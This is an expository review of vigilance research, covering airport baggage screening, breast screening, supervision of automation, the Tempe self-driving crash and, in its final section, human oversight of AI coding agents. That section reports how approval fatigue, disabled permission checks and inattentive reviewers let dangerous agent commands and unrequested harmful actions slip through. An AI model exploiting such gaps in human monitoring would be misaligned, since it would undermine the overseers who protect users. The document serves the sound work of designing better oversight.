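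The newsletter *Science & Security Issue 29* (2023) recommends that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Its publisher, CASRA, is a Zurich organisation that supplies training software to airports, and CASRA's chairman co-wrote the study. The evidence supports the recommendation for remote screening at moderate rates. The evidence is much weaker for a full hour, because the average session ended after 35 minutes. Differences between screeners also mattered far more than time and event rate, so an airport might gain more by helping its weakest screeners than by changing everyone's shifts.

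### Planted threat images

All these airport results depend on planted signals. The machine projects a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag. As Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, a message then tells the screener either that the threat they reported was artificial or that they failed to report it in time. In the four-month study, about 2.2% of images contained a planted threat, or roughly one every five minutes at the average pace.

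Planted threats let managers measure the hit rate, which they could not otherwise know, but not the false alarm rate. When a screener rejects a bag with no planted threat, the bag may still contain a forbidden bottle, and the records don't show whether it did.

Measuring a single screener's performance reliably also takes time. Buser's thesis recommends at least 100 planted images per person. At the airport in the field study, that would take about 36 of the usual 20-minute sessions. Even then, a screener who caught 86 of the 100 might have a true hit rate from about 79% to 93%.

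Some planted images are easier to recognise than real threats. Screeners who rated a sample for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) found visible flaws or an unrealistic scene in 34% of the images. A screener can score a hit on such an image by noticing the flaw. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions an undercover operation in which screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives. That figure and the 86% come from different places and methods, but the gap between them is a reason not to read 86% as the share of real bombs that screeners would find. Buser's thesis, however, found that scores on planted images were a valid guide to how well screeners detected real objects in covert tests.

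Planted images should also make screeners readier to report a threat, as planted signals do in the laboratory, and they provide feedback that the job otherwise lacks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that some airports base retraining, rewards or penalties on screeners' scores on these images. Only hits count towards the score, so a screener can raise it by rejecting more bags, which makes passengers wait longer.

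Hit rates at airports may therefore have stayed steady partly because the measurement involves realistic planted signals and feedback, both of which helped observers in some laboratory studies. Screeners' results are a poor guide to monitoring jobs without planted signals.

Hospitals could plant images of cancers in the same way, but many programmes already have two people read each woman's images as a safeguard. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over a second reading.

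### Two readers and a million women

In breast screening in England, two readers examine each woman's mammogram (breast X-ray), and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. Both readers usually worked through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so if their attention faded during the batch, they were both least attentive to the same women's mammograms.

Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined four years of records from one centre and found that seven readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The fall in recalls could mean that readers were missing cancers or raising fewer false alarms.

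Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) proposed a remedy in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. In a randomised trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 centres over a year from 2012, the second reader examined half of the batches in reverse order. The results, published in 2016, showed that the reversal made no difference to the number of cancers found.

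This is good evidence against reversing the order, but weak evidence that readers' attention holds up. Suppose each reader catches 90% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 80% in the second, their misses are independent, and a cancer is found if either reader catches it. If they read in the same order, both miss 1% of the cancers in the first half and 4% in the second, or 2.5% on average. If they read in opposite orders, both miss 2% throughout. Even with a ten-point decline, then, reversing the order would catch only one more cancer in 200. With roughly 5,000 cancers in each arm of the trial, that is about 25 more, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 100.

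The batches were also short. The median was 35 women, which takes about 40 minutes at the average pace.

### Readers between breaks

Readers often went through several batches without stopping, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues returned to the trial's records to follow them beyond a single batch. Their 2024 analysis covers 360 readers and 1,069,566 women. They counted any gap of 20 minutes without a decision as a break, and compared results by how many women's mammograms the reader had examined since the last break.

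| Women read since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As a session went on, readers worked faster and recalled fewer healthy women, while the number of cancers they found did not reliably change. Sensitivity (d′) stayed about level and the criterion rose, so readers seem to have become more cautious about recalling women, as observers do about reporting targets in many laboratory tasks. This caution did little harm, apparently because the extra women recalled early in a session had only slight signs that mostly turned out not to be cancer.

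The researchers conclude that there was no significant vigilance decrement, but their figures leave room for a small one. For every five further women, the odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 women, that is about 8% fewer cancers found, and the interval runs from 21% fewer to 3% more. (The published factors are rounded, so these are rough figures.)

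In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, the number of cancers found did fall, by 5% over the first 100 cases after a break, and false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues present this as partly in conflict with their own result, but their estimate for the first 100 women also works out at a fall of about 4%. The same small loss may well have been present in both studies, but distinguishable from chance only in the Norwegian one.

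Breaks unexpectedly brought back some of the false alarms. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, and in both cases the rate fell as they read on. On the clock test, a half-hour's rest restored lost hits, but the screening readers had lost few hits.

A smaller study, *Take a break* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2023), looked directly at breaks. It followed 45 readers through a set of 40 three-dimensional scans, which contained far more cancers than usual and took an average of 106 minutes to read. The 21 readers who had a break felt less tired afterwards than the 24 who did not. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but a modest difference would be hard to detect with only 40 cases.

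### Why declines are small at work

Smith and Lucaccini complained that nobody had shown a decline in an industrial job, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues have since made a similar point. They note that only four of some 600 medical database entries on the vigilance decrement were studies of real work, though they overlooked Meuter and Lacherez. The newer studies give some idea of why the large losses found in the laboratory don't appear in real jobs.

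Control over the pace is the best-supported reason. Mammogram readers whose attention lapses for a moment can take longer over the image instead of missing a cancer. Baggage screeners have less freedom because passengers are queuing, and in the field study they had at most 20 seconds for each image. Their hit rate stayed steady when images came slowly but fell when they came fast, as expected if control over the pace matters.

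Expertise probably helps as well. English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and experts can often sense within a quarter of a second that something in an image is abnormal, so they probably lose less than a beginner would when they search for less time. But none of these studies compared experts with beginners over the same long session. In a one-hour baggage simulation by Chavaillaz and colleagues, beginners did equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked. Every group could take breaks, so the experiment can't show whether beginners would have declined without them.

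Letting screeners stop when they choose may protect their attention, but it also distorts the evidence. A screener who feels tired and leaves after 25 minutes is not counted in the hit rate at 50 minutes, which then describes only the sessions that were going well. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing sessions of similar minimum length, and the fall in recalls remained. This comparison rules out the explanation that naturally quick readers with few recalls created the pattern by working longer. It can't show how readers would have done if they had been required to continue after they wanted to stop.

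The counts of misses are incomplete too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted a cancer as missed if it was found within three years. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at screening, while other cancers that a reader could have seen were found later or never reached the records. Such errors should be about equally common early and late in a session, so they are more likely to make a decline harder to detect than to hide it completely. Misses of planted threats can be counted fully, but they may not show how well screeners find real ones.

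Randomly assigning people to fixed sessions of 20, 40 and 60 minutes would separate these explanations better, if nobody could leave early. Such an experiment may be impossible at a working airport. The aviation authorities permitted the four-month study only on the condition that the researchers monitor detection regularly and stop at once if security was at risk.

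## People supervising automatic machines, 1983 to 2026

Baggage screeners and mammogram readers examine every image themselves, but in an automated plant or vehicle, a machine does the continuous work and a person watches for failures. These failures are the signals the person must detect, so signals become rarer as engineers improve the machine. The person usually also has to take over when it fails.

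In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this arrangement tends to go wrong. She wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her central irony was that a more advanced control system may depend more heavily on its human operator.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator ends up with two tasks, monitoring the machine and taking over from it.

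Taking over from an automatic system requires skill. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. This skill and knowledge of the plant both fade without use, so a long period of monitoring can turn an expert back into a beginner. But operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have their skills.

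The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. In plants under manual control, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer has no time for this.

Bainbridge cited the vigilance research in Norman Mackworth's 1950 report for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that people cannot do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults, and that an automatic audible alarm has to do it. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator will not check it carefully after it has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can copy down readings without taking them in.

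The last step in her argument applies even to an operator whose attention never fades. A company installs a computer because it controls the process better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing so. If the computer weighs more information than the operator can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the judgement that the company thought inadequate when it installed the computer.

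### How far the clock test supports her

Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that it is "impossible" for people to keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. This claim is much stronger than Mackworth's results support. In his clock test, detection fell by only about a tenth after the first half hour, and it did not fall at all when observers had feedback.

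A control panel also differs from the clock, which makes the comparison uncertain. A double jump was over in a second, while a high temperature stays on the dial until someone deals with it, so an operator has many chances to see it. But Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the reading looks normal until the controller can no longer compensate. Faults in a good plant are also far rarer than signals on the clock, which came at least 24 times an hour. We cannot tell from Mackworth's results how well people would watch if they had to wait months for a signal.

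Her main practical conclusion doesn't depend on such a strong claim, because the plant needs an alarm even if an operator misses only one serious fault in ten. Her points about fading skill don't rely on the clock test. But the half hour is a poor guide to how long a supervisor can safely work, since much of the decline in laboratory studies came sooner.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because gradual failure is harder to notice.

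She opposed making signals more frequent, a remedy that vigilance researchers had often suggested, because artificial failures of the computer would teach operators not to trust it. She cited an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A fake autopilot failure makes the autopilot look unreliable, at least until someone explains it. Planted threats at airports avoid this problem, because a fake gun in a suitcase doesn't cast doubt on the X-ray machine.

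A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Missing failures while busy with something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice when automation fails. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some people the routine's reliability was constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes.

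After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. For some people in the constant group, the automation performed poorly throughout. People may therefore stop checking even poor automation, as long as it behaves consistently.

The fall in detection after 20 minutes resembles a vigilance decrement, but it occurred when people had to steer and manage fuel as well as monitor the system. They could then save effort by neglecting the one task that seemed not to need them. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

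Complacency depends on trust in the machine and on competing work, while the vigilance decrement depends on time spent watching. Observers at Mackworth's clock had no automatic machine to trust and nothing else to do, yet their performance declined. The two effects are easy to confuse because trust also takes time to develop. One way to separate them is to give people a rest, which should largely remove a vigilance decrement, but people will still trust the machine as much as before.

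Missed failures don't prove complacency either. Suppose a machine has two faults an hour, each visible for ten seconds. A glance at a random moment has one chance in 180 of catching a fault. If engineers improve the machine until it has one fault in 100 hours, the chance falls to one in 36,000. A pilot who also has an aircraft to steer would be right to look at the better machine less often, and would probably miss a larger share of its faults as a result. To show that the pilot was complacent, a researcher would have to compare how often the pilot looked with how often the pilot should have looked.

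### A single failure

People in the 1993 experiment had repeated evidence that the automation could fail. Reliable automation may run for years between failures, so in 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested how well people notice a single failure. The failure came in the first or last ten minutes of a half-hour session. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engine display, and a third did a simple vigilance task.

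More people caught the failure when it came early, both in the group with three flight tasks and in the group with the simple task. The group that only monitored the engines did equally well whether the failure came early or late. A vigilance decrement is the natural explanation for the result on the simple task, since people had no other work to distract them. The result with three flight tasks could be due to a decrement, growing trust in the automation, or both.

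The design is realistic but gives little information, because a session with one failure produces only one hit or miss. A small difference between early and late failures would be very hard to detect.

### Handing the task back

If people stop checking a task because a machine does it, giving them the task back for a while might help. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe this approach, called adaptive automation, as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks.

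Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested the effect of briefly returning an automated task to human control. Over three half-hour sessions of simulated flight, automation handled the engine task while people did the tracking and fuel tasks. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

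All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took manual control for ten minutes caught significantly more afterward. This supports Bainbridge's idea of a short hands-on period in each shift, though she proposed it to preserve skill and the experiment measured monitoring.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Running the engines by hand may have reminded people what a malfunction looked like, made them trust the automation less, or given them a change of task. A comparison group that did something unrelated for ten minutes could have tested the last explanation. Choosing only the poor monitors also requires a way to score people, and an employer whose machines rarely fail will have little to score them on.

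### Simulated drives in automated cars

Partly automated cars have turned ordinary motorists into supervisors. In a level 2 car, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* cites an estimate that 60% of new vehicles sold in 2025 would have such a system.

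In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people watch for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. By the end, participants were detecting 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacting more slowly. They found the work demanding and stressful. The loss is larger than the average of ten percentage points that Teichner found in older laboratory studies, provided that participants detected more than a third of the hazards at the beginning.

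Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) announced the team's next experiment, which varied how hard the drivers had to work. Sixty licensed drivers, averaging about 20 years old, each watched a straight road in fog while the simulated car drove at 60 mph. Every two or four seconds they passed a car waiting at a junction, which was visible for about a third of a second. Roughly one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button to report it.

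Detection fell after the first ten minutes and then leveled off. It was worse throughout the drive when waiting cars came more often or when drivers could not predict which side the next one would be on. The decline was 20% in the hardest version and 6% in the easiest, but each version had only 15 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also calculated that sensitivity fell, and took this as evidence that the task had overloaded the drivers. This conclusion is doubtful because their measure, A′, can fall when people grow more cautious, and false alarms did drop along with hits. Hazards had also been nearly twice as common during practice as in the main drive, which may have steepened the decline. Monotony may also reduce vigilance in automated driving, according to *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, from the Technical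 University of Munich.

The decline is clear, but the task resembled a clock test set in a driving scene. Real drivers don't judge a waiting car every two seconds, and most obstacles stay in view for longer than a third of a second. Hazards were also extremely common, with 64 in 40 minutes in the faster version. Corcoran and colleagues reported in 2019 that one partly automated car on the road needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, which is at least two and a half hours at 60 mph.

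Cabrall and colleagues (2016) had already found little overlap between classic vigilance tasks and those in published driving experiments. Greenlee told Rice University that the research "clearly shows" drivers are not staying alert, but button presses in simulated fog do not support so strong a claim.

### Drives on real roads

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) tested people driving a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, with the automation on and with it off. They timed the drivers' responses to a separate detection task over eight consecutive periods.

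Performance on the detection task declined more over time when the automation was on than when people drove the same cars by hand, so the ordinary tiredness of a long drive cannot fully explain the decline. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences between the cars to the design of their displays and controls.

However, the experimenters added the detection task to the driving. A driver who responds slowly to their signal may still notice a lorry braking ahead, so the results don't show how many more hazards drivers would miss.

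*Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024) also compared the two kinds of driving, and its title states the result. A pilot study in a simulator found no decline in either kind, but with only nine participants it could easily have missed one.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

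The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second then, in case the alarm was false or the operator took control, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the car would have avoided the woman with that braking on in 17 of 20 variations of the crash.

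The operator was therefore the last safeguard, and her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. A camera in the car recorded her face. She looked down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The last look began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time.

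The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and found no evidence that she was tired. It listed Uber's poor supervision among the contributing causes. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet so that it could run more cars.

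Managers could check the camera recordings but seldom did unless someone had reported a possible violation. In less than a year, they still caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones through these few checks. Nine lost their jobs and nine had further training. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

### Complacency or decline?

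The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. But the investigators could not measure how much she trusted the car, and people also look at their phones in cars they steer themselves.

The evidence for a vigilance decrement is weaker. The operator's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. The show on her phone was already playing when the trip began. Visual Expert, a website on human error, calls the NTSB's conclusions surprising because the agency accepted that people are poor at monitoring automation. This is a fair objection to putting most of the blame on one operator, but attention that fades during a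 watch cannot explain why she was looking at a phone from the start.

One crash could not have shown that the operator's attention had declined, even if she had kept her phone in her bag and missed the woman while looking straight ahead. Suppose one operator always misses 10% of hazards, while another starts at 10% and reaches 20% after 40 minutes. A miss at 40 minutes is only twice as likely for the second operator, so it is very weak evidence of which kind of operator was driving.

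Even a large set of crash records would have the same gap as the RAF's records of submarine sightings, unless researchers also knew how long operators had spent at each stage of a drive and how many hazards they had handled successfully.

### Safety drivers and remote supervisors

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and limited each operator to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. Under its earlier rules, operators could drive for four and a half hours before a required break. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

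The camera would probably have caught the operator in Tempe within minutes. It is less useful when a person stares at the road while thinking about something else. The break most directly addresses a decline over time, but two hours is long compared with the ten minutes after which detection fell in the simulator studies.

Some companies could instead supervise automated cars remotely. A supervisor who watches several cars at once has the same difficulty as Jerison's observers with three clocks. A supervisor who waits for alerts from the cars avoids the long watch, but this works only if a car detects trouble in time. The car in Tempe sounded its alert just 0.2 seconds before the impact.

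As of 2026, there appear to be few published measurements of how safety drivers or remote supervisors perform over a whole shift. Companies that film their operators could measure how much time they spend looking away from the road in each ten-minute period after a break, averaged over thousands of drives. To find out whether operators who are looking at the road still notice hazards, the companies would also have to stage some on a closed track, both early and late in a shift.

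## Human oversight of AI systems: what the findings imply for its design

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own. Within a few minutes it may edit files, run commands and send data to other computers, whereas the car a safety driver watches does one task. Developers and lawmakers rely on people to catch the agent's mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce its risks. That definition covers several jobs, and the findings from radar watches and factory lines apply to some better than to others.

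### Three oversight jobs

One oversight job is approving an AI agent's actions before it takes them. Claude Code is a programming agent made by the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its default settings in March 2026 required the user to approve every file change and every command. That can mean hundreds of prompts a day. Since August 2026, new sessions on the company's individual and team plans have instead used an automatic check called auto mode by default.

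Another job is watching agents as they run. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions going at once and checks them when he needs to.

People also review outputs that a filter has flagged or someone has sampled. When the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, the same engineer goes back to checking each item himself. Reviewers may also do what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, looking for patterns over days or weeks so that they can correct the system.

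| Task | Event rate | Prevalence | Who sets the pace | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock test | 60 a minute | About 1% | The clock | One simple judgement, on a signal that is gone in a second |
| Factory inspection | Often several a minute | From one in a million to over 10% | The belt or the inspector | A search for several kinds of fault |
| Approving actions | Up to hundreds a day | Unknown, probably low | The user, since the agent waits | Working out what a command would do |
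| Watching running agents | No clear unit to count | Unknown, probably low | The agents | Following several tasks at once |
| Reviewing selected outputs | Depends on the quota | Higher if the selection is good | The reviewer or a deadline | Judging a finished piece of work |

Approval prompts resemble the clock test because they are repetitive and nearly always harmless. But a prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it, so a short lapse should cause a delay rather than a miss. The judgement is also much harder, because the user has to understand the command and compare it with what they wanted, which they may have to remember from an hour earlier.

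Watching several agents at once is more like watching Jerison's three clocks. Events continue whether or not the person is looking, and noticing a deleted database ten minutes later is much less useful than preventing the deletion.

Reviewing AI outputs most resembles factory inspection. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. That is about 15 seconds per answer, three times what the lens inspectors had per lens, but a written answer takes much longer to judge.

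### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems that grade exams and some that serve as safety components of products. An ordinary programming agent would usually fall outside this category. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

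- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

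Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left its text unchanged but postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as exam grading, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff, so that organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

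The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Those logs could help to measure a decline in reviewers' attention if they also recorded who reviewed what, and when.

The two articles deal with over-reliance more directly than with fading attention. Neither limits how long someone may watch without a break or requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers miss. By comparison, EU rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes at a time. Making overseers aware of automation bias may also do little by itself. On Mackworth's clock test, telling observers when to be especially alert did not stop their performance from declining. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the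 law focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

Technical standards could add detail, but most are unfinished. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

### What users approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the figure at 93% and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

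A high approval rate is not evidence of a vigilance decrement, because it doesn't show whether people approve more readily late in a session than early on. It isn't good evidence of carelessness either, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were harmful. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

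Other figures show more clearly that people want to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

### What reviewers catch

To find out how many dangerous commands people notice, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

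The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. Even so, these objections don't easily explain such a large gap.

This study did find a decline, with testers refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. It measured the decline over the number of prompts rather than minutes, and it compared different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who clicked quickly reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may have been overrepresented in the late results. The announcement gives no false alarm rate, so the fall could be due to lapses, lower sensitivity or a growing expectation that every prompt was harmless.

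The decline explains very few of the misses; the larger problem was poor detection from the start. If all the testers had done as well as those who encountered the command early, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, which would have prevented 36 of the 910 misses.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to these modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

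*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied finished code rather than single commands. In a laboratory, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible checks in two, and passed them but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

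People found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of agents did no better than infrequent users.

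Detection did not fall during the session, but the study was a poor test for a decline. Each person had only two hidden defects to find and saw their results halfway through. Faulty code also made up two thirds of the tasks, which should have kept people more suspicious than they would be at work.

### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer checks them all. Suppose also that the reviewer is as good as the factory inspector in the earlier example, with a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 2%. On average:

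harmful actions caught = 0.85 × 10 = 8.5

false alarms = 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

At ten seconds an action, the review takes 28 hours. Someone then has to investigate more than 200 flags, of which only about 4% are correct, so that person also has a monitoring task in which targets are rare.

If the hit rate falls to 73%, the reviewer catches 7.3 harmful actions on average instead of 8.5. Nobody could detect this decline by counting catches, because the count typically varies by about one by chance. A reviewer who did as badly as Anthropic's testers would catch 1.4.

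### Shorter spells and rotation

Working in half-hour turns kept detection steady on the clock test, but breaks made no reliable difference to professional baggage screeners in a one-hour simulation. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotating the people who oversee agents, but they do not test the idea.

Rotation can only restore the performance a person has lost during the watch. Even if rest had completely reversed the decline in Anthropic's test, testers would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Rotation makes most sense where an employer has found, by measuring, that people detect well at the start of a shift and less well later.

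The main drawback of replacing a tired reviewer is the handover. The new reviewer has to learn what the user wanted and what the agent has already done. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early for a similar reason, to get a feel for the process. If the handover is rushed, the fresh reviewer may miss more than the tired one would have. Programmers who supervise their own agents usually have nobody to take over, but they can put off risky approvals until after a break.

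### Planted errors

Planted errors let an employer measure misses, as planted threat images do at airports. Anthropic's test shows that this is possible with agents without running anything dangerous. As at airports, 100 planted errors are enough to measure a hit rate of 85% to within about seven percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.07

That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who misses most errors, but not to track a modest decline. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 73%, the employer would need about 180 planted errors early in the watch and another 180 late in it.

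Planting 100 errors among the 10,000 actions also raises the prevalence of errors from 0.1% to about 1.1%. As with planted threat images, this should make reviewers more willing to report a problem. They may catch more of the real errors, but each percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds about 100 flags on correct actions.

Someone has to write convincing errors to plant and keep replacing them as reviewers learn to recognise them. The most likely failure is that reviewers get good at spotting the planted errors but miss mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

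### Feedback

Feedback kept detection steady on the clock test but barely helped the men in Texas. In the programming study, people fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round. After seeing the results for their first three solutions, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. Everyone saw their results, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence hardly changed and remained almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

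A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and overall, people did equally well before and after a visible failure. The pattern is worth testing again but too weak to base a design on.

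Giving reviewers feedback takes work because someone has to establish which approvals were mistakes. Some harm, such as leaked data, may go unnoticed for months or forever. If reviewers hear only about failures that became obvious, they will learn to catch those and stay confident about the rest. Planted errors avoid this problem because the people who plant them already know the right answer.

### Active work

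In simulated flight, ten minutes of manual control improved people's later monitoring. Programmers could similarly write or test some of the code themselves. This might also preserve the skill they need to judge the agent's work, which seems to matter because the advanced programmers did much better.

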